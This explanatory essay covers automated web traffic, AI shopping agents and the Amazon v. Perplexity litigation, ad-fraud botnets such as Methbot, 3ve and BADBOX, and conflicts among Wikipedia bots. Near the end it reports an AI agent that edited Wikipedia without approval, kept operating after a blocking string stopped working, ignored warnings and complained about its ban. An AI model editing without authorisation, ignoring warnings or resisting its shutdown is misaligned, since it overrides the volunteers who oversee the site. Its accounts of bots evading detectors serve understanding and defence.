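Bots now probably make up about half of web traffic, but published figures range from about a quarter to nearly three-fifths. The security company Imperva put automated traffic at 53 per cent in 2025, up from 51 per cent the year before (*Bad Bot Report 2026*, 2026). Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5 per cent of requests for web pages in June 2026 (reported in Osmonbekov, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, 2026). DataDome, another security company, counted only about 26.5 per cent across more than 75,000 customers' sites in the year to June 2026 (reported in Pogorelec, *Nearly two-thirds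 of tested websites fail every bot test*, 2026).

The figures differ partly because companies count different things. Suppose 100 people and 100 bots each open one page. Each person's browser also downloads 49 images, scripts and other files, while the bots take only the text. Bots then make 50 per cent of the page requests but only 2 per cent of all requests. Each company also sees only its own customers' traffic, and shops and newspapers attract different bots.

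Detectors miss disguised bots, which lowers the figures, and count some people as bots, which raises them. All three companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit when the problem looks large. They do agree that automated traffic is growing faster than human traffic.

AI agents still produce only a small part of this traffic. HUMAN Security, which also sells bot protection, reported that agent traffic grew by 7,851 per cent in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level, but it had started from almost nothing. By December 2025, agents made up 1.7 per cent of AI-related traffic, according to PPC Land (2026). Most of the rest came from crawlers that collect pages in bulk to train AI models.

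### When a bot brings a customer

A bot on a shop's payment page may now be an AI agent spending a real customer's money, though for years shops could assume that such bots were malicious. In September 2026, new automated traffic appeared on the websites of one large telephone company, the day after a technology company launched a personal agent. The visitors signed in, passed a second security check, read bills and put phones in shopping carts. They looked like ordinary desktop browsers until a browser update came out. The telephone company's customers took about two weeks to install it, but almost all of the automated traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all the machines.

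The telephone company let the traffic continue and kept watching it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes this case from the security company Cequence, along with one in which attackers' bots posed as an AI agent. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. The attackers were testing stolen passwords, so every visit went to the sign-in page, and every attempt failed. These fake visits were about one and a half times as numerous as the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five whole industries.

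An agent's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it is legitimate, and so is its appearance. Arkose Labs, another seller of bot protection, judged 77.4 per cent of agent sessions on its customers' sites between July and September 2026 to be legitimate. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that 97.7 per cent of those sessions carried no verified identity. One agent, Instinct, used techniques so common among attackers that 96.8 per cent of its sessions looked risky, yet Arkose linked none of them to an attack.

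Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do. A visitor that only tries to sign in and always fails is hostile, whatever it calls itself. In Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85 per cent only read pages or compared products, so a site could let most agents in and reserve its extra checks for payments and account changes. This is easier than guessing who the visitor is, but a patient thief may look like a customer until the last step.

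### Signed identities for agents

A system called Web Bot Auth could stop impostors from using an agent's name. The company that runs the agent publishes one digital key and keeps a matching one secret. The agent uses the secret key to sign its requests, and the site checks the signature against the public key. An impostor that copies the agent's name still can't produce the signature. As with signed email, the signature shows who operates the sender, but not whether a customer sent the agent or what it has come to do.

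ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests, but signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list four agents that don't do it, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. When the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, only one of the seven agents failed to complete the tasks: Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which is a good reason not to sign. Signatures will probably spread only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

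### Amazon against Perplexity

The best-known dispute over agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer intrusion. A district court in California found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026). In March 2026, the court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued.

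Perplexity appealed, and on 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled that order in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. The browser on the customer's computer fetches the page from Amazon. The assistant takes a picture of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The law punishes a person who enters a computer without permission, and the judges decided that the customer was the one entering, using the assistant as a tool.

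This reasoning may not protect an agent that runs in the cloud, where the operator's own machines fetch the pages. The judges also left other legal claims open. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, as quoted in WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and relied on contract law, since customers agree to Amazon's conditions when they open an account. At that point, no court order kept Comet off Amazon, and the district court had not yet ruled on the new complaint.

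Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service, and Meta had refused. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. This objection is about who gets to influence the customer, and Amazon has its own shopping assistants.

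### Proposed rules for access

The court's decision leaves shops free to block agents by technical means and developers free to look for ways around the block. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) call for public rules to replace this contest. They propose that anyone who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. The agent would have to identify itself and show that a user had authorised it, and the site would have to disclose which agents it blocks and why. A site could restrict agents only to prevent a specific harm, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and would have to use the mildest measure that worked.

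Under these rules, Amazon could keep Muse out if it had evidence that the agent mishandled passwords and no milder measure would work. It probably could not block the agent to protect its personalised pages. A site would have to publish its policy on agents, but could presumably keep the details of its tests secret.

Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent, unlike a friend who borrows a password, gets no private benefit from the visit. That is true of the software, but the company behind it may charge a fee or learn what people buy. They also acknowledge that agents cost sites money. Some platforms told them that an agent answering a single user's question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human visit. Agents also don't look at advertisements. The researchers reply that people may already use ad blockers, but sites can tolerate those more easily while most visitors still see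 the ads. Shops would recover some of the loss from sales. A news site that depends on advertising would need another source of income, such as charging agents for each page.

In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, which Pattison and colleagues describe as very close to their own work. They also think the Federal Trade Commission could use existing law against companies that sell subscriptions and secretly block subscribers' agents.

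### People and sites caught in between

Blind people can't solve picture puzzles, and the spoken alternatives are often hard to understand. Invisible checks avoid that problem but may mistake some people for bots. Somebody who uses a keyboard, a screen reader or voice commands may never move a mouse, and a password manager fills in a box all at once. Wang and colleagues detected agents by these same habits. A detector trained on 56 students would have had few examples of such visitors, if any. Some disabled people may also come to depend on agents to use badly designed websites, and blocking agents would shut them out again.

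People who protect their privacy have a similar problem. Users of a virtual private network (VPN) or the Tor network share an address with many strangers, and one abusive user can ruin that address's reputation. Privacy browsers hide or change the details that fingerprinting scripts read, so their users can resemble bots in stealth mode. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7 to 15 per cent of real traffic.

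The maker of a phone or computer could help by vouching that a request comes from a genuine device, without revealing whose it is. Apple can already do this for its devices. This would spare many people from having to solve a puzzle, but it would leave out those with old or unusual devices, and a bot owner could still buy many genuine phones.

The contest costs small websites money even if no attacker is interested in them, because AI crawlers use up their bandwidth and raise their hosting bills. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots made about 35 per cent of page views but caused at least 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Crawler traffic is more expensive because crawlers work through everything, including obscure pages that only the main data centres hold, while human readers mostly want popular pages, which are stored on servers around the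 world.

Large publishers can sue AI companies or sell them licences, but a hobbyist may not know what robots.txt is, or may use a hosting company that doesn't allow changes to it. The easiest defence is often Cloudflare, which offers a free switch that blocks known AI crawlers, a trap that leads them through pages of machine-written filler, and a system for charging them per page. Fayolle and colleagues note that about 23 per cent of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Sites that rely on it can also fail when it does, as in November 2025.

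Archives and libraries can be harmed both by bots and by the barriers against them. In a 2025 survey by the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with cultural institutions, 39 of 43 respondents had seen a recent rise in traffic, and most of those blamed AI crawlers. These institutions exist to give the public access, and every barrier against bots makes that harder. The Internet Archive also needs its own bots to save copies of web pages. In August 2025, the discussion site Reddit began blocking it from most of its pages because AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from the archived copies. Those discussions may now disappear without a public record.

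## Fake audiences for online advertising

Most websites try to keep disguised bots out, but a website funded by advertising can earn money when they visit. Advertisers usually pay each time an ad appears or someone clicks on it, and a program can load a page and click as well as a person can. Invalid traffic is the advertising industry's term for ad views and clicks that do not come from a real potential customer. Some of it is accidental, because search engines' bots load ads while reading pages. The rest is mostly fraud by people who build audiences of bots and sell them.

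### From page load to payment

Suppose a reader opens a recipe page that has room for one ad. Code in the page contacts a supply-side platform, a company that auctions space for websites. The platform sends out a bid request describing the page, the reader's device and its internet address. Demand-side platforms, which buy space for advertisers, reply with bids. The auction ends within milliseconds, before the page appears. The winner's ad then loads, and a small piece of code in it reports one view.

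A verification company may check the visit twice. Before the auction, its program compares the reader's IP address and browser with lists of known bots, so the advertiser's platform can decline to bid. After the ad loads, a script looks for the traces that fingerprinting uses, and the company can remove the view from the count if they suggest a bot.

No money changes hands when a fake view is recorded. The advertiser typically pays for many views in one sum, and each company in the chain takes a fee and passes on the rest. A fake view earns the seller money if it is still in the count when the seller gets its share.

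Each fake view earns very little. Suppose an advertiser pays $7 for a thousand views of a video ad, and intermediaries keep half. The seller gets $3.50 per thousand, or about a third of a cent per view. An infected TV box that plays 20 hidden ads a day would earn the seller 7 cents a day, or about $26 a year. A thousand boxes would bring in about $26,000 a year, which is less than many people's salaries, and a million would bring in about $26 million.

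It is safer for a fraudster to take a few cents from each of a great many devices than to run each one constantly. A box that played 30-second ads around the clock would produce 2,880 views and about $10 a day, but no household watches television like that, and even a simple check would detect it.

### Methbot and 3ve

The most detailed public account of such businesses is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of eight men for running two of them, Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve").

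The Methbot scheme ran from September 2014 to December 2016. Its leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, owned an ad network with contracts to place ads on real websites. His group instead loaded mostly blank pages on more than 1,900 rented servers in Dallas and elsewhere. It passed these pages off as those of well-known publishers, imitating more than 5,000 domains, and offered the ad space on them for auction.

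The servers also had to pass as people. Zhukov's programmers made them simulate mouse movements, scroll down the page and play videos for 60 to 90 seconds, because advertisers often refused to pay for shorter views. He wanted about 40 per cent of the visitors to look as if they were signed in to Facebook. To hide that the servers were in data centres, the group leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and registered many of them under the names of home internet providers. One member had a leasing company assign fewer addresses to certain small cities to fit their populations.

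The men behind 3ve, which ran from December 2015 to October 2018, used other people's computers, so they did not need to forge home internet addresses. At one point they had access to more than 1.7 million infected machines, about a million of them in the United States. Each machine loaded fake pages in a hidden browser. In May 2018 on Long Island, an infected computer at a business in Blue Point loaded an ad for a nonprofit hospital in West Islip. Nobody saw the ad, though the visitor must have looked like a likely patient.

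The 3ve group also checked whether security companies had flagged any of 9.7 million addresses, and it kept flagged computers away from ad platforms that relied on those companies. From January 2016 to May 2017 the group took in more than $29 million, or about $1 a month for each of the 1.7 million computers.

White Ops, a security company now called HUMAN Security, exposed Methbot in a white paper in December 2016. The group responded by deleting more than 120,000 emails. Investigators were more secretive about 3ve. Google and White Ops identified it in 2017, and Google referred the case to law enforcement (Google, 2018). Police in Malaysia arrested one of its leaders, Sergey Ovsyannikov, in October 2018. Once the coordinated shutdown began, activity in the largest part of the operation fell almost to zero within 18 hours, according to HUMAN Security. Ovsyannikov and a colleague later pleaded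 guilty, and Zhukov received a ten-year prison sentence in 2021.

Prosecutors and private investigators gave very different figures for the two schemes.

| | Prosecutors | Private investigators and press |
|---|---|---|
| Methbot's fake views | 16 million on one day in October 2016 | 200–300 million a day |
| Methbot's income | $56,000 on that day; more than $7 million in all | $3–5 million a day |
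| Sites that 3ve imitated | More than 86,000 domains | More than 10,000 websites |
| 3ve's income | More than $29 million in 17 months | More than $30 million profit in 2017 |

The Methbot estimates come from White Ops' 2016 white paper. At $3 million a day, Methbot would have passed the prosecutors' total of $7 million in three days. White Ops used an average price of about $13 per thousand views, while the Methbot group's own records for one October day work out at $3.50. Intermediaries' fees may explain part of that price difference. The number of views accounts for even more of the overall gap, and White Ops may have counted views that nobody paid for. Prosecutors include only what they can prove, so their $7 million is a minimum.

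The website count for 3ve comes from White Ops (2018), and the profit figure comes from a press report that PYMNTS repeated. The income figures for 3ve are closer to each other than Methbot's, but they are for different periods. Oddly, the prosecutors' count of imitated sites is the higher one, even though the indictment covers only one branch of 3ve.

### Fraud on cheap TV boxes

Several of the largest recent operations run on cheap Android TV boxes, some of which come with malicious software installed. Zorz (2026), in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*, describes one such operation, BADBOX 3.0, which HUMAN Security disrupted in November 2026. The boxes play video ads in a hidden window and send bid requests that falsely name well-known streaming apps as their source. At its peak, BADBOX 3.0 produced about 40 billion bid requests a day, more than 4 per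 cent of the internet television traffic that HUMAN observed.

VASTFLUX, the previous record holder, made 12 billion requests in a day, according to HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence and Research Team*. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining botnet*, reports that the second version of BADBOX made 5 billion requests a week. HUMAN Security (2026) exposed NewsJunkie, in which a group of sellers passed off fake traffic as viewers of local news and other television apps.

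| Operation | Made public | Devices | Fake bid requests at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3ve | 2018 | 1.7 million infected computers | 3–12 billion a day |
| VASTFLUX | 2023 | 11 million | 12 billion a day |
| BADBOX 2.0 | 2025 | More than 10 million | 5 billion a week |
| NewsJunkie | July 2026 | Imitation televisions | Nearly 2 billion a day per seller |
| BADBOX 3.0 | November 2026 | Infected TV boxes, number unknown | 40 billion a day |

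A bid request is only an offer, so these figures are a poor guide to revenue. On the October day in the court records, Methbot sent 442 million requests and sold 16 million views, or one for every 28 requests. At that rate and Methbot's price, BADBOX 3.0 would have earned $5 million a day. If it had sold one view per thousand requests, it would have earned $140,000 a day. ShadowBot, which imitated 35 million mobile devices, cost advertisers just $2.5 million, according to Mumbrella's *Doubleverify uncovers Shadowbot fraud scheme impacting mobile and CTV ads*. That is about 7 cents per device.

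Sometimes the device's manufacturer is behind the fraud. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that Videostrong, a maker of Android TV boxes, deliberately built a backdoor into more than 1.3 million of them and sold access to criminals. Some of the buyers used the boxes to report views of ads that had never appeared. Google requires manufacturers to pass security tests, but Videostrong's boxes loaded the malicious code only after the owner first switched them on. Google and its partners took down the control servers in late October 2026. The buyers had also spread their software in other ways, so Google and its partners expected the takedown to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices.

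### Who gains from not looking

An ad exchange that keeps 15 per cent of each sale earns $1,050 from a million views sold at $7 per thousand. If it finds and removes 100,000 fake views, it immediately loses $105. Advertisers might pay more for the remaining views, but only if they can tell that this exchange has fewer fake views than its rivals. An agency that buys ads for a client has a similar problem, because cheap fake views make its campaign look efficient.

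The advertiser usually sees a report of totals, which looks much the same whether people or bots viewed the ads. The advertiser can hire a verification company, but that company's detector is also a program. Zhukov's group studied such detectors, and in October 2016 he found that one American company's system did not flag his servers as fraudulent. The largest verification companies charge mainly by the number of ads they measure, so missing a bot does not directly reduce their fees.

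In 2018, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether major companies were showing "willful blindness" to ad fraud, according to Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. But companies also have reasons to look for fraud, since a large advertiser that discovers it can demand a refund or leave. Companies that normally compete worked together against the 3ve ad-fraud operation. The publisher Arena Group told Adalytics that bots usually make up 25 to 30 per cent of visits to its sites. It tries not to show them ads, partly because bot traffic would distort its own planning.

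### The Adalytics dispute

Adalytics, a company that analyses ad campaigns, published its report in March 2025. It is usually hard to prove that a visitor is a bot, so Adalytics used the records of three web crawlers that were certainly bots and were not run to commit fraud. One belongs to HTTP Archive, a research project that records how web pages are built. This crawler identifies itself as a bot, and its name has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. Another belongs to URLScan, which checks pages for security threats, and this crawler does not identify itself as a bot. Adalytics did not name the owner of the third.

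The crawlers had saved the ads they received, in some cases for years. Thousands of advertisers, including the US Navy and the government's health insurance site, had paid to reach people but had ads delivered to these bots. The main dispute became whether the advertisers had also paid for those views.

On some sites, Adalytics could also see how a tool from the verification company Integral Ad Science classified visitors. The tool mistook bots for humans 17 per cent of the time when they declared themselves to be bots, and 77 per cent of the time when they did not. In February 2023 it correctly identified URLScan as a bot on a quilting blog, but the bot still received an ad for the Grand Ole Opry, a music venue in Nashville. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, compared identifying bots that declare themselves to recognising a sock puppet that holds a sign saying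 "I am a sock puppet", PPC Land reported. According to AdExchanger, the errors may have occurred because companies relied on outdated tables of internet addresses.

DoubleVerify (2025), a rival of Integral Ad Science, called the report inaccurate and misleading. The industry's standards separate general invalid traffic, which a program can catch with lists of known bots and data centres, from sophisticated invalid traffic, which takes deeper analysis to find. They allow a company to remove general invalid traffic after an ad has loaded but before billing, so an advertiser need not pay for an ad that reaches a bot. DoubleVerify estimated that less than 0.3 per cent of ads reach such bots because of technical limits on checking before the auction, and it removes those views afterwards.

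DoubleVerify also found that more than 90 per cent of the published examples came from URLScan, although the report had emphasised bots that announce themselves. The company reviewed 115 examples and found no sign of its own measurement in 62 of them. It concluded that it had correctly identified every bot for which it still had full data, and added that Adalytics has its own services to sell.

The objection about URLScan is fair, and *Adalytics*, an early AdExchanger article on the report, was later corrected on that point. But failing 17 per cent of the time to detect a bot that announces itself is hard to excuse, and DoubleVerify's review of its own work cannot explain another company's errors. Adalytics wrote that invoices and detailed records from some clients suggested that they had paid for ads shown to declared bots. It did not estimate how often this happened, and warned that it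 could not tell from its public data which company was at fault. An advertiser would have to match each ad view with its bill to find out, and many cannot get records that detailed.

### Estimates of the total loss

The US Association of National Advertisers and White Ops estimated that bots would cost advertisers $6.5 billion in 2017. Juniper Research put losses from ad fraud at $51 million a day in 2019, or about $19 billion a year. The World Federation of Advertisers had projected more than $50 billion by 2025. Campaigners now often cite another Juniper figure, $84 billion a year.

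Income on that scale would require about 4,000 operations earning as much as 3ve did, or 2,000 even if intermediaries kept half the advertisers' money. Most fraud may go undiscovered, but no court has examined fraud on anything close to that scale.

The estimates vary partly because they cover different things. Some count only bots, while others include ads that real people could not see or that appeared on a worse site than the advertiser had paid for. Most also multiply a rate of fraud by total spending, so if advertisers spend $700 billion a year, each percentage point adds $7 billion. Measured rates differ widely. In the 2017 study, bots received 37 per cent of one advertiser's campaign, whereas DoubleVerify puts the average for declared bots and known data centres well below 1 per cent. Refunds complicate the estimates further, because an advertiser loses nothing on a fake view that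 an exchange removes from the bill.

Even the trend in ad fraud is unclear. PPC Land (2026) reported that DoubleVerify's measured rate of fraud and invalid traffic had fallen by 41 per cent in North America and 45 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A few months later, HUMAN Security announced what its *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* calls the largest ad fraud operation ever disclosed. Both can be true, because DoubleVerify measured ads in campaigns it monitored in 2025, while HUMAN counted bid requests, most of which probably never led to a sale.

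### Public lists of authorised sellers

Methbot could sell ad space on imitation news sites because buyers had no easy way to check who was allowed to sell space on the real ones. In 2017 the industry's standards body, IAB Tech Lab, introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a website lists the companies that may sell its ad space. A buyer's program can compare the seller in a bid request with the list and ignore sellers that are not on it. A similar file, app-ads.txt, covers phone and television apps. The sellers.json file, introduced in 2019, lists the sellers that an ad platform represents, so buyers can check a seller against the platform's list as well as the website's.

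Bashir and colleagues at Northeastern University tracked ads.txt for 15 months and published the results in 2019. More than 60 per cent of the publishers they followed among the 100,000 most popular websites had adopted it, and buyers generally seemed to respect it. But they also saw major exchanges buying ad space from unauthorised sellers, and many of the ads.txt files contained errors.

In 2020, Integral Ad Science described 404bot, a fraud scheme that invented pages on real publishers' sites and sold ad space on them by exploiting long lists of authorised sellers that nobody had checked. The company estimated that the scheme cost advertisers at least $15 million.

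BADBOX 3.0 should have been easier to catch. According to Zorz, the apps behind its requests were not listed in the imitated apps' files, where those files existed. A buyer who checked the files could have refused all of these requests, yet the operation grew to 40 billion requests a day. It is not known how many buyers failed to check.

The lists identify the seller but not the viewer, so an authorised seller can still supply bots. Other methods try to authenticate the bid request. IAB Tech Lab's ads.cert adds a digital signature that makes the request harder for a fraudster to alter. Roku, which makes television devices, adds a watermark to ads sold through its system. Digiday credits the watermark with protecting Roku's buyers from CycloneBot, a scheme that could imitate 1.5 million devices. Such a check works best against imitation televisions and may not help when a genuine device is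 infected.

### Costs for people outside the contest

The owner of an infected box pays for the electricity and internet connection that the fraud uses. Many boxes are also part of residential proxy networks, which rent out the owner's connection to strangers. If a stranger uses it to test stolen passwords, the attack appears to come from the owner's home, and websites may start treating everyone in the household as a bot.

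*Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) describes how another botnet, Kimwolf, used weaknesses in proxy networks to infect other devices on the same home connections. Investigators also found the Videostrong software in telehealth devices and karaoke machines. *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had not published a list of affected models, so owners may have trouble finding out whether they are affected.

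Honest publishers lose money both because fraudsters sell fake ad space under their names and because the extra supply lowers the price of real space. Fake clicks can also hurt small advertisers. *Google Breaks Up Ad Fraud Botnet Hitting Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) describes a network of 2 million devices whose fake clicks used up small companies' budgets. If a local plumber's daily budget runs out by nine in the morning, customers won't see the plumber's ads for the rest of the day.

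Fake clicks also distort ad spending, because many advertisers let a program move money to wherever ads get the most clicks. Suppose readers of a real news site click 5 times per thousand views, and bots on a fake site click 50 times. The program will shift the budget to the fake site, and the real one will lose income even though its readers' behavior hasn't changed. A tenfold difference is realistic, since DoubleVerify found that AI bots made up to ten times as many clicks as people in some unprotected campaigns. If the program also learns what a typical "customer" looks like, it may keep targeting visitors who resemble the bots after the fake site is gone.

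### When an AI agent sees the ad

AI companies' crawlers have already increased invalid traffic. General invalid traffic rose by 86 per cent year on year in the second half of 2024, according to DoubleVerify (2025), and bots linked to AI tools, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, accounted for 16 per cent of it. These crawlers are fairly easy to classify because they buy nothing.

An AI agent that shops for somebody is harder to classify. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find running shoes for under $100. The agent opens a review site, clicks on an ad that no person sees, and buys the shoes. The Media Rating Council, which sets the industry's measurement standards, wrote in 2020 that invalid traffic may include any "non-human traffic", and it lists automated browsing as an example of sophisticated invalid traffic. By that standard the click is invalid, even though it led to a sale to a real customer.

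The same agent might open thirty other pages while it compares prices, and load ads for cars and holidays that it ignores. Those advertisers have no reason to pay. But if every agent were counted as a bot, the shoe sale would be excluded too. Counting every agent as a person would charge the car maker for ads the agent ignored, and would let fraudsters pass off bots that click on ads as shopping assistants.

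Advertisers could count agents separately from people and pay for an agent's view only when the agent buys something. This would remove the profit from fake agent views. However, websites that show ads without selling anything would earn nothing from most agent visits, giving them another reason to block agents.

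## Wikipedia bots and pricing programs: conflict and collusion nobody planned

Programs can interfere with each other even when their owners want the same thing. Wikipedia is a good place to study this because it keeps a public record of every edit. Volunteers run bots that repair links, remove vandalism and update notices on the site. In 2014, bots made about 15 per cent of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions.

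### Ten years of bots undoing each other

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) looked for disagreements between bots on 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, which undo an edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times.

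Bots also edit far more than people do. Reverts of other bots made up only 0.2 per cent of the English bots' edits, compared with 7.9 per cent for people reverting people. But in 46 per cent of the pairs where one English bot had reverted another, the second had also reverted the first, compared with 9 per cent of such pairs among people.

The bots were also slow, typically taking about a month between reverts, because they work through articles in order and Wikipedia limits how fast they may edit. People get alerts about articles they follow, and many of their reverts came within about two minutes. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to help "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions,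 whose naming rules differed slightly.

### What the reverts were for

The study got a lot of press coverage, and its findings surprised Geiger and Halfaker, two researchers who had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and had both worked for the foundation that runs it. For their 2017 paper, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, they collected 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another in articles, from seven language editions up to 2016. In 93.9 per cent of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. Half of the reverts undid an edit more than two months old.

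One supposed fight was over a page that redirects readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash in its title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This counts as a revert, but both bots were running the same code and doing the same job. Any disagreement would have been between the two editors, and they were probably just following a style guide that had changed.

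Repairs like this one and updates to the links between languages made up 95.8 per cent of the reverts. Addbot, the busiest bot, reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. Wikipedia had just moved its language links to a central database, and Addbot was deleting the old copies. Its operator had asked for and received permission first.

Geiger and Halfaker sorted the rest using the short descriptions that bots leave with their edits, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that at most 4 per cent of the reverts were real conflicts. The share falls to about 0.5 per cent when counting only pairs of bots that reverted each other more than once on the same page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert. This count may leave out a few very slow disputes.

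One of the few real conflicts was between Mathbot and FrescoBot. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote each link in a long form. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened the links, and Mathbot lengthened them again the next day. Readers saw the same links either way. The bots did this 41 times on one page between April 2010 and October 2012 before anybody noticed.

In July 2016, the Wikipedia bots CyberBot II and AnomieBOT made 41 reverts on a single page in four days. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to footnotes whose links had died, but a bug made it delete part of the footnote, and it described each of these edits as "Rescuing 1 sources". AnomieBOT, which repairs broken footnotes, put the missing part back. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages.

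To tell whether two bots are in conflict, an investigator has to find out what each was meant to do and whether somebody had asked for the change. A count of reverts and the bots' own descriptions are not enough. Records of sudden price moves are similarly ambiguous, because one large order can look much like many programs reacting to one another.

Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict that editors had not already noticed and resolved. That is reassuring, although they would have had more trouble recognising a dispute that nobody had discussed, especially outside English. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves thought the pattern they had found ended when the language links moved in 2013.

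### How Wikipedia approves and stops bots

Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot's operator to get approval for each task before the bot edits articles. The operator describes the task in public, and a committee of experienced volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, usually allows a short trial. Every bot has its own account, which names the operator, and the operator has to repair any damage. A bot should not normally make more than 20 edits a minute, and tasks that aren't urgent should run slowly enough for people to review them. Bots generally may not correct spelling without supervision, because nobody can foresee all the false positives.

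Many Wikipedia bots have a stop button on their user page in case they misbehave. If a bot doesn't have one, an administrator can block its account. After several editors complained about CyberBot II, its operator switched it off, fixed the bug and posted an explanation. It helped that everyone could see who the operator was, and that the operators of both bots wanted the footnotes to work.

In March 2026, an AI agent edited Wikipedia without the required approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an account of that name wrote several new articles before volunteers recognised the style as machine-written. When they asked, the agent replied that it ran on Anthropic's Claude. One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding, and the agent went silent. Another editor blocked the account. About a week later the string no longer worked, apparently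 because the operator had changed the agent's code, and the agent used its talk page to file a complaint about the editors' conduct. Editors then blocked it from that page as well.

The agent edited at about the speed of a person, so a limit of 20 edits a minute did not help detect it. It also chose its own articles, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, whereas the approval process assumes that an operator can describe the task in advance. Another suspected agent appeared on 19 March. It was hidden behind household internet connections and ignored editors' warnings until they blocked it.

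### The $23 million book about flies

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen recorded what happened next in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. If P is profnath's price and B is bordeebook's, the two rules are

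P(new) = 0.9983 × B(old)

B(new) = 1.270589 × P(new).

Putting the first into the second gives

B(new) = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B(old) = 1.2684 × B(old).

Every round therefore raised the price by about 27 per cent. The first row of the table shows the prices on the day the laboratory found them. Bordeebook's price comes from Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The other rows follow from the two rules.

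| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |

Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day, within a dollar of the figure in the table. Ten rounds from the start give the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Each round multiplies the price by the product of the two sellers' multipliers. If that product is above 1, the price grows without limit, however sensible each rule looks on its own. With profnath undercutting by 0.17 per cent, any markup above about 0.17 per cent would have made the price rise this way. If the product is below 1, the price shrinks. Two sellers who both undercut by 0.17 per cent would halve the price in about 204 rounds, which takes nearly seven months at one round a day and under four hours at one a minute.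 The fund's selling program in 2010 had a similar threshold, above which each round of sales was larger than the last.

Undercutting a rival by a few cents is an obvious strategy, but Eisen could only guess why bordeebook charged 27 per cent more than profnath. He thought that bordeebook probably didn't have the book and was relying on its better customer ratings to get an order, after which it would buy profnath's copy and send it on. The markup would cover the cost and leave a profit.

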